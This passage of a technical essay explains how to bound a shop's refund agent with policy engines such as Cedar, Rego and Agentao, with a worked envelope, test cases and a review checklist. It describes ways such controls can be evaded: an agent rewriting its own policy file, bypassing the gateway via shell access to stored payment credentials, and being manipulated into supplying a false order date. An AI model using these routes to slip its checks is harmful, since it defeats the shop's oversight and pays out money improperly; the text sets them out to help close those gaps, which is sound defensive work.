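- If the function that identifies the user or the one that adds context fails, the developer can choose between an exception, a refusal and letting the call proceed. Jinno recommends refusal, which isn't the default.

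Jinno also reports that Strands refuses a call whenever Cedar's evaluation produces an error. If that includes an error in a single policy, Strands would refuse the second refund on an order with a missing `refunded` field, which Cedar itself would allow. Jinno didn't test this case, so the shop should test it.

A running agent can receive new policies without a restart. Jinno changed the policy file, called `reload()`, and the same agent could then delete the record. Strands keeps the old policy if the new file has a syntax error or if nobody calls `reload()`, so a shop that uploads a lower refund limit may have agents that still apply the higher one. Jinno's script rewrote the policy from the same process as the agent. An agent with a tool for writing files might be able to rewrite it too, unless the operating system prevents it.

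### Open Policy Agent beside the gateway

Open Policy Agent leaves enforcement to other software, so the shop has to supply the gateway. The engine usually runs as a sidecar, a separate process on the same machine, and answers queries over HTTP. For the refund, the gateway sends the JSON input to `/v1/data/refunds/authz` and gets back `{"result": true}`. A tool call's arguments are already JSON, so the gateway adds only what the agent mustn't supply, such as the purchase price. The gateway also needs a time limit after which it refuses the call, in case the engine has crashed.

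Policies reach the sidecars in bundles, which are archives of Rego files and data. Each sidecar regularly checks a server for a new bundle and keeps the old one if the server is down. Refunds can therefore continue during an outage, but a lower limit takes effect only after the next successful download. If the shop runs ten sidecars, some will apply the new limit before others. The shop can also sign its bundles so that sidecars reject any altered ones.

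The engine can send a log of its decisions to a server, including the input, the result and the bundle version for each one. Someone asking in March why the agent paid out €150 in January needs the version, because the limit may have changed since. The input may include private customer details, so the policy author can write rules that remove chosen fields before the log leaves the sidecar.

In August 2025, Open Policy Agent's founders and many of their colleagues moved to Apple from Styra, the company that had led its development. The project stayed in the CNCF under the same licence. Its "graduated" status there doesn't guarantee how many people will work on it next year, so a team choosing it now should check recent releases and who is making them.

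### How long a decision takes

AWS explains that Cedar has no loops, so evaluation takes O(n) time in common cases. Doubling the input therefore about doubles the evaluation time, though this doesn't tell us how many milliseconds an evaluation takes. Cutler and colleagues, who developed Cedar, compared it with Rego in 2024 using three example applications with generated data, and found Cedar roughly 40 to 80 times faster. That result is now more than two years old.

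Even a difference that large hardly matters for an agent. Suppose a model takes two seconds to produce a tool call and an engine decides in 0.2 milliseconds, about what FORGE's monitor took in its airline test. An engine 80 times slower would take 16 milliseconds, less than 1% of the model's time.

Other steps can take longer than evaluating the policy. Brooker's rule needs the purchase price, so something has to query the order database first. A separate gateway adds a network trip, which Strands avoids by evaluating policies in the agent's process. The shop should therefore measure the whole delay, from when the agent sends the call to when the tool receives it. It should measure at its busiest hour and look at the slowest 1% of calls as well as the average.

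### What the gateway can't see

AgentCore's policies cover only the calls that pass through the gateway. Suppose the refund agent can also run shell commands, and the password for the payment service is stored on the same machine. An attacker who controls the agent's next step could then contact the payment service directly, and the log would show no refusals even though the policy was correct. To prevent this, the shop can give the password only to the gateway and block the agent's other network connections. The shop can also use Strands to check local tools that never pass through a gateway, but that check runs inside the agent's process.

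The arguments of a call may also be false, since the model writes them. Yet one of AWS's example policies for AgentCore forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order under this condition:

```
context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now
```

The current time comes from the system, but `context.input` holds the tool's arguments, so the model supplies the order date. An attacker who persuades the agent to enter last week's date can get a refund on a two-year-old order, unless the tool checks the date itself. AWS's bulk-discount policy has the same weakness because it excludes limited editions by checking a list of product types that the model provides.

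Even when a call's arguments are accurate, they may not show what the tool does. Suppose the shop's `update_order` tool triggers a refund when an order's status is set to "lost in transit". The call contains an order number and a status but no amount, and a policy on the action `refund` doesn't apply to it, even though the shop pays out money. Someone who knows the software has to list each tool's effects before writing its policy. *Agentao*, a system discussed below, explicitly excludes a related problem, how an outside service behaves after it receives a request, because no check before the call can guarantee that behavior.

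### What should follow a refusal

When a tool call is refused, the model receives the refusal and has to decide what to do next. If the agent requested a €95 refund for an €80 order, a message such as "the refund exceeds the purchase price" lets it try €80, whereas "Access denied" doesn't indicate what to change. In one of Jinno's tests, a user without permission asked for a deletion. The refusal mentioned only a Cedar policy, but the model sensibly guessed that it should advise the user to consult an administrator. A shop that wants a particular next step should put it in the message, but leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the score that triggers a fraud filter.

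Some tool calls need a response other than yes or no. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents that responds to each tool call with "allow", "prompt" or "deny". "Prompt" pauses the call until a person or the surrounding application confirms it. Without confirmation, the model receives a message that the call was cancelled. The shop could use "prompt" for refunds above €200, which need a manager's approval.

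Agentao makes its decision in a fixed order:

1. It denies calls that fail its built-in safety checks.
2. In read-only mode, it denies any tool that can change something.
3. It applies prohibitions that hold only for the current task.
4. It goes through the rules of the user or the surrounding application, and the first match decides.
5. It does the same with the rules of the current permission mode.
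6. If nothing has matched, it prompts for tools that require confirmation and allows all others.

Cedar denies by default, but under the last step here, a known tool that no rule mentions can run without confirmation unless its developer marked it as needing one. Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative, and it does reject unknown tools and malformed calls. But a broad "allow" rule in the fourth step ends the procedure before Agentao reaches the confirmation requirement in the sixth.

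Agentao also approves or denies every call in a batch before running any of them, so simultaneous transfers could together exceed a cap on the total paid so far. The same can happen in Dogwood when a policy counts only completed calls. Jin and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantees for their design.

AWS warns that people tire of approving requests when confirmation is the main safeguard. A manager who confirms 200 refunds a day will soon stop reading the requests, so the shop should reserve prompts for cases where a person's judgment could change the outcome.

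Besides a third answer, vehicles need a way to reach a safe state. When a gateway refuses a refund, the money stays where it is, but a car at 100 km/h is still moving when heavy fog puts it outside its ODD. It has to bring itself to a safe state, for example by stopping at the side of the road. *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？* (车圈寻访社, 2026), an article by a Chinese motoring publisher, reports that China's standard GB/T 45312-2025 requires carmakers to declare each condition on its list as allowed or not allowed. In a condition that isn't allowed, the system must reportedly either block activation or exit safely. The list also covers the driver's attention and the vehicle's own state.

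| System | Possible answers | If the author didn't mention the case |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, in AgentCore or Strands | allow, deny | deny |
| Agentao | allow, prompt, deny | prompt or allow, depending on the tool |
| Vehicle under GB/T 45312-2025 | drive, block activation, exit safely | the carmaker must declare every listed condition |

An agent in the middle of a task can resemble the moving car. Suppose it is exchanging a broken vase for a customer. It cancels the original order, and the gateway then refuses the refund. The customer now has neither a valid order nor the money, and repeating the refusal doesn't help. The shop needs a fallback that restores the order or passes the half-finished case to a person, with a note of what the agent has already done. It would be better still for the agent to check that the refund is possible before it cancels anything.

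Handing over the whole conversation takes more than refusing one call, so the software around the agent has to do it. The Cedar check in Strands is part of a wider mechanism that can refuse a call, change it, ask for confirmation or guide the model. The shop would still have to write the component that stops the agent and alerts a member of staff when a message arrives in Portuguese.

### Sharing limits with another organisation

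With OpenODD, a city could publish its conditions once, and every carmaker could compare them with its own vehicles. At the concept stage, the University of Warwick said manufacturers could also use that document to choose their tests. For example, a vehicle that can't exceed 50 km/h doesn't need motorway tests. ASAM lists 22 participants in the project behind version 1.0.0, and one was a local authority, Oxfordshire County Council. ASAM doesn't name the council among the organisations that wrote the finished standard.

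Organizations that use OpenODD can still define their terms differently, because the format works with any taxonomy. Volkswagen, for example, has developed its own. Richter said at the seminar that the industry first has to agree on its terms, and other speakers blamed differing interpretations of ASAM's standards for incompatible tools. ASAM is now working with SAE on an ODD taxonomy, J3259.

Another approach is to exchange decisions instead of the conditions behind them. NDS Association, an industry group for navigation data, describes a system in which a server evaluates conditions for each road or lane, marks it ALLOWED or PROHIBITED, and sends the result to the vehicle. The vehicle takes this result into account when deciding whether automated driving may start. This resembles a policy engine and a gateway. The vehicle can use the result without implementing the server's taxonomy, but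 its maker can't tell from PROHIBITED alone whether the reason was fog or roadworks.

Most permission policies are used only in the system they were written for, because they refer to its users and tools by name. Even two systems that use Cedar may need different versions of a policy. In AWS's examples for AgentCore, the user has the type `AgentCore::OAuthUser` and the action is `AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund"`. The Strands policies in Jinno's tests use `User` and plain action names such as `Action::"search"`. The TypeScript version of Strands can add a prefix to these names, but the Python version that Jinno tested can't.

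If the shop copies its AgentCore policies into Strands without changing the names, a `permit` for `AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund"` no longer matches anything. The agent can't pay refunds, so someone will notice. A `forbid` with the old name doesn't match either. If the shop has added a general `permit` to get refunds working again, the `forbid` is still in the file but blocks nothing. Supplying the tool definitions to Strands would expose the unknown action at startup.

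## A complete envelope for a refund agent

Suppose a shop that sells only in euros wants an envelope for its refund agent. The shop and its files are invented. The agent may refund at most €200 per order and €1,000 in any 60 minutes. It must look up the order first, and the order may be at most 30 days old. It must not refund anything while the order database is degraded, meaning slow or returning old data. The developers have tested the agent only on conversations in English and German.

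### The document

The layout below is based on the YAML that VeriODD reads, with a type, a unit and a source added for each value. It follows OpenODD's style but isn't a valid OpenODD file.

```
name: refund agent
version: 3
mode: restrictive

attributes:
  amount:      {type: integer, unit: EUR cent, source: tool call}
  order_total: {type: integer, unit: EUR cent, source: order database}
  hour_total:  {type: integer, unit: EUR cent, source: event log}
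  looked_up:   {type: boolean, source: event log}
  order_age:   {type: integer, unit: hour, source: order database}
  database:    {type: [normal, degraded], source: health monitor}
  language:    {type: [en, de, other], source: language detector}

authority:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    amount: "> 0 EUR cent"
    order_total: "<= 20000 EUR cent"
    hour_total: "<= 100000 EUR cent"
    looked_up: true
    order_age: "<= 720 hour"

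design_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    database: normal
    language: [en, de]

refund_allowed:
  INCLUDE_AND: [authority, design_conditions]

records:
  order_total:
    owner: head of customer service
    reason: larger refunds need a manager
  language:
    owner: head of development
    reason: no tests in other languages
    evidence: test run 31, model version 7
    otherwise: hand the conversation to a person
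```

Both totals include the refund the agent is requesting. `order_total` adds it to earlier refunds on the same order, so two refunds of €150 on one order break the limit. `order_age` counts hours and rounds up, so an order placed 30 days and ten minutes ago is recorded as 721 hours old. The database state is a design condition because the age and the earlier refunds both come from that database, and nobody tested the agent on wrong values.

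The limits need quotation marks because an unquoted `>` at the start of a YAML value introduces a block of text. An ordinary YAML parser would therefore reject the `> 12 m` in the example from Rafie and colleagues. VeriODD has its own grammar, so it accepts the unquoted limit.

The `records` part is for people. Following ISO 26262, Skoglund and colleagues say every safety requirement needs a unique identifier, a status, a level of criticality, a scope and an owner. This example shows only two records, but a real envelope would have one for each limit.

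### The translation into Cedar and Dogwood

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore policies can read only the tool's input arguments, although according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide* they can also read the clock. The shop therefore has to declare the language, the database state, the order's age and the order total as arguments of the refund tool before the engine can use them.

The agent would then fill in these arguments itself. To prevent this, the shop puts a small program, the connector, between the agent and the gateway. The connector overwrites the arguments with values from the sources in the envelope and adds a conversation number to each call. Only the connector has the credentials for the gateway.

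With shortened names, the permission covers four of the five authority limits:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund",
        resource == Gateway::"shop")
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"get_order"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.conversation: context.input.conversation,
    output.order_id: context.input.order_id
  }
}
when {
  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
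  context.input.order_total_cents <= 20000 &&
  context.input.order_age_hours <= 720
};
```

The temporal part requires a successful lookup of the same order in the same conversation. The lookup needs a permission of its own:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"get_order",
        resource == Gateway::"shop");
```

The hourly limit goes into a prohibition, so that no later permission can override it:

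```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund",
        resource == Gateway::"shop")
when temporal {
  exists (total: Long).
    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (pos: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 1h (Action::"refund"::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.amount_cents: cents
      } && tp(pos)))) == total
    && total > 100000
};
```

The author doesn't have to write this by hand, because AgentCore's drafting tool now covers temporal policies too, according to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

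The two design conditions become prohibitions as well:

```
@advice("hand over")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund",
        resource == Gateway::"shop")
unless {
  context.input has language &&
  ["en", "de"].contains(context.input.language)
};

@advice("try later")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund",
        resource == Gateway::"shop")
unless {
  context.input has database &&
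  context.input.database == "normal"
};
```

The hourly limit is supposed to cover the whole shop, but Dogwood adds up only the events of one session, and a session belongs to one caller. The connector therefore has to sign in to the gateway as a single caller and send the same session ID for every customer. The first policy compares conversation numbers so that an order looked up for one customer doesn't count as looked up in everyone else's conversation. The shared sign-in also hides the customer's identity from the policies, so the connector must check that the order belongs to the customer making the request.

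Two refunds sent at the same moment on the same order could each pass the €200 limit check, even if together they exceed it, because the database hasn't recorded either one yet. The payment tool should check the order's refund total again in the same database transaction that records the payment.

### What the translation drops

| Clause | What survives | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| `order_total` | The number 20,000 | The unit, except in the argument's name, and the reason for the limit |
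| `hour_total` | The number and the window | The unit, and the fact that the limit covers the whole shop |
| `looked_up` | The matching lookup | Nothing, but Dogwood adds an expiry of one hour |
| `order_age` | The number 720 | The unit, except in the name, and the rule to round up |
| `database` | The word "normal" | The list of permitted values |
| `language` | "en" and "de" | The list of permitted values and the link to test run 31 |

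Each clause also no longer records where its value comes from. If a developer later removes the connector, the policies still pass validation, but the agent supplies the order's age itself.

The lists of values disappear because the generated schema turns every string argument into a plain `String`. A policy that compares the database state with "nromal" would therefore pass validation. Here the mistake would block every refund, so the shop would notice it within minutes.

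An annotation such as `@evidence("test run 31, model version 7")` can record the link to the tests as text. The engine ignores it, so if the shop installs model version 8, the clause still accepts English and German without any evidence for the new model. A short program in the shop's release process could compare the version in the annotation with the one about to go live and stop the release if they differ.

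### The hourly limit in Rego

The hourly limit is the hardest clause to write in Rego, because the gateway has to supply the history with each request:

```
package refunds

hour_total := sum([r.amount_cents |
  some r in input.refund_requests
  r.time_ns > time.now_ns() - 3600000000000
])

deny if hour_total + input.amount_cents > 100000
deny if not is_array(input.refund_requests)
```

The unit of money survives in the name `amount_cents`, but the 60 minutes have become a bare number of nanoseconds.

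The square brackets after `sum` create an array, which keeps every entry. Curly brackets would create a set, which keeps only one copy of equal values. Five earlier refunds of €190 would then add up to €190, and a sixth would bring the total to only €380. This error would not show up in a test where all the amounts were different.

The gateway must also add each authorized refund to the list before it sends the next query. If it sends six queries at once with the same empty list, the engine allows all six, however carefully the author wrote the rule.

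### Six test requests

Unless the table states otherwise, each order is ten days old and has had no refund. The agent has looked up the order and has refunded nothing in the past hour, the conversation is in English, and the database is normal.

| Request | Decision | Deciding value |
|---|---|---|
| €180 after a lookup | allow | All limits hold |
| Exactly €200 | allow | 20,000 ≤ 20,000 |
| €200.01 | deny | 20,001 > 20,000 |
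| Six refunds of €190 at once, on six orders | allow five, deny one | €950, then €1,140 |
| €80 in a French conversation | deny, hand over | Language is "other" |
| €80 with no language value | deny, hand over | Language is missing |

**A €180 refund after a lookup** is allowed because the permission matches and no prohibition applies. But the agent has to wait for the lookup result before it requests the refund. AWS records a response only shortly after the call completes, so an agent that sends both calls together will probably be refused. The refusal message should include an instruction to try again after the lookup.

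A refund request for exactly €200 tests the comparison operator. If the policy used `<`, as AWS's sample policy mistakenly does, the engine would refuse a refund that the rules allow.

A refund of **€200.01** doesn't match the permission, so the engine refuses it by default. This test is simple because the amount is in whole cents. If the tool took euros as a JSON number, AgentCore would convert the amount to a decimal, which has enough places for 200.01. A tool that took whole euros could round the amount to 200, which would pass.

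**Six refunds of €190.** The engine decides one request at a time and counts each one it authorizes:

190, 380, 570, 760, 950, 1,140

Only the sixth total exceeds €1,000. A policy that added up responses would let all six through. The amounts are deliberately equal so that they also reveal the error of collecting them in curly brackets in Rego, which creates a set and drops duplicates.

Only the order in which the requests arrive determines which customer is refused. That customer has as good a claim as the other five, so the agent should queue the refund and explain the delay. The refused request doesn't use any of the allowance, because AgentCore records it as an error. A refund of €50 would still pass, bringing the total to exactly €1,000. After an hour, the five earlier refunds leave the window and the sixth customer can have the full €190.

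In **a conversation in French**, the amount, the lookup and the order's age all meet their conditions, but the detector reports "other", so the language prohibition applies and the engine refuses the refund. The annotation is an instruction for the surrounding software to call a person.

When there is no language value, the `has` test is false, so the prohibition applies. Without `has`, the refund would go through. The shop should test this case by switching the detector off, because sending an empty string tests a different case.

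### Why the language clause matters most

The amounts and the age limit record a manager's decisions about money. The language clause exists only because the developers don't know how well the agent understands French, not because anyone at the shop decided that French speakers should get no refunds.

An author who starts from the usual material for a permission policy would leave out the language clause, because neither the terms of sale nor the refund tool's original arguments mention the language of a complaint. The resulting policy could pass every solver check and would allow the €80 refund for a complaint in French. Starting from an ODD requires the author to ask what conditions the developers tested, and language is one of the first answers.

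The clause also differs from the €200 limit in that it expires when the language model is replaced. The list of languages should then be empty until someone repeats the tests.

Even a correct language clause at the gateway can catch a mistake only when the agent calls the refund tool. If the agent misreads a French complaint and tells the customer that no refund is due, it never makes that call. The shop should therefore check the language when the conversation begins and keep the gateway's clause as a second check.

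The language clause also raises a question of fairness. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes a taxonomy for the ODDs of AI systems in general and lists language among the protected characteristics, along with race, religion and disability. The shop has a good reason to keep an untested agent away from French complaints, but if English speakers get refunds in a minute and French speakers wait three days for an employee, the clause has made some customers worse off. The shop should measure that delay, because a long one is a reason to test the agent in French.

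### Published proposals for agents

Besides protected characteristics, Khlaaf's taxonomy has four categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, and the assets at risk. Khlaaf searches for hazards by going through combinations of categories and asking what could go wrong in each. This helps an author find missing attributes, but the taxonomy doesn't provide limits or a file format.

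The closest proposal to the shop's envelope is a working draft from September 2026. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, define a profile for each deployed agent. Its scope has five parts:

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy level, from T0 (the agent only reads or suggests) to T4 (it acts without approval at the time of the action). O is the ODD, covering the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and C is the set of controls around the agent. The shop's agent would be at T4 for most refunds, with "read" and "move funds" in A⁺. When it hands over a French conversation, it behaves more like T3, where the agent asks a person for help, so a single level doesn't fully describe it.

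One of the paper's worked examples is an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime at a retail bank. It may read case data, draft a report and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case or contact a customer. The ODD covers two patterns of suspicious transactions. The profile explicitly excludes other patterns, such as terrorist financing, and other jurisdictions. It is valid for one month, or until the model, the tools, the covered patterns or the controls change materially.

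Hsu and colleagues also record the source of each field, meaning whether a statement in the profile comes from a measurement, a configuration file, a signed document or an employee's word. The shop's `source` instead names the program that supplies a value while the agent is running. An envelope needs both, because a well-tested limit is useless if the agent supplies the number that the limit checks.

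Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, apply the idea to agents that defend computer networks. Their ODD is a set of permitted combinations:

ODD ⊆ assets × time windows × data sensitivity × responses

In their example, the agent may isolate a test machine by itself, but it needs two approvals before it touches a customer-facing service. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent may only give advice. Without this rule, an agent could make the mistake in one of their scenarios, where it sees an approved data migration renaming files in bulk, takes it for ransomware and cuts the server off. The agent had no way to know about the migration because the ODD didn't include the migration window.

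| | Shop's envelope | Hsu and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Language, database state | Use case, data, customers, jurisdiction, cost of failure | Assets, time windows, data sensitivity |
| Actions | One tool with numerical limits | Twelve classes, permitted or prohibited | Permitted and forbidden responses |
| Outside the conditions | Refuse, then hand over or try later | Halt, refuse or escalate | Approval or advice only |
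| What ends its validity | Nothing yet | A date and a list of changes | Failed recovery tests suspend the agent's authority |

Kang and colleagues also define the probability that a qualified person can intervene within a set time, a measure that would suit the shop's handovers. For French conversations, the shop could record how often a French-speaking employee takes over within two hours.

Neither proposal has much evidence behind it yet. Hsu and colleagues say their next step is to profile real deployments, and Kang and colleagues reasoned through two scenarios without running an agent. Hsu and colleagues also expect the agent to recognize when a request is outside its ODD, and they test whether it does. The shop uses a detector outside the agent to check this, which is safer when a customer may be trying to mislead the model.

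Several related formats start from permissions or documentation instead of an ODD. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a machine-readable file of rules, obligations and required evidence for one deployment. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) introduces a profile that records what a company authorizes an agent to do. The IETF's *ADL* (2026) is a draft format for describing agents that includes permission boundaries and is meant to work on any platform.

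The shop should take at least the expiry and the exclusions from Hsu and colleagues. Both fit into a few lines:

```
review_by: 2027-01-05
void_if: [new model, new prompt, new tool, connector change]
not_covered: [exchanges, goodwill payments]
```

### A checklist for someone else's envelope

A reviewer can go through these questions with the envelope in one hand and a test copy of the agent in the other.

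1. **Which agent is it for?** The envelope should name the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Compare them with what is running today.
2. **What is missing from the attributes?** Read twenty conversations that went wrong and look for a cause that no attribute describes, such as a photo.
3. **What does each number count?** Send a request exactly at each limit and another one unit beyond it, through the real tool in test mode.
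4. **Who supplies each value?** Have the agent state a false order date. If the decision changes, the agent controls a value that it shouldn't.
5. **What if a value is missing?** Switch off each source in turn. Every refund that needs the missing value should fail.
6. **What happens to something new?** Add a harmless tool that no rule mentions and see whether the agent can use it.
7. **Which requests share a total?** Find out whether a limit covers a conversation, a customer or the whole company. Then send enough simultaneous requests of equal size to exceed it.
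8. **Who can change each limit?** A limit on authority needs the name of a manager. A limit on competence needs a test report for the current model.
9. **What happens after a refusal?** Follow one refused case until the customer has an answer, and time it.
10. **Do people really check what they approve?** Look at how long approvals take and how often someone rejects a request. Hsu and colleagues suggest slipping in wrong but harmless proposals, which the software intercepts, to see how many the reviewers catch.
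11. **Is there a way around the gateway?** Search the agent's machine for passwords and open network connections that lead to the payment service.
12. **When does the envelope expire?** If it has neither a review date nor a list of changes that void it, ask when someone last repeated the tests.

A reviewer with time for only one of these should choose the eighth. If every limit in an envelope has a manager's name and none has a test report, the envelope is a permission policy, and its author still has to find out under what conditions the agent works.
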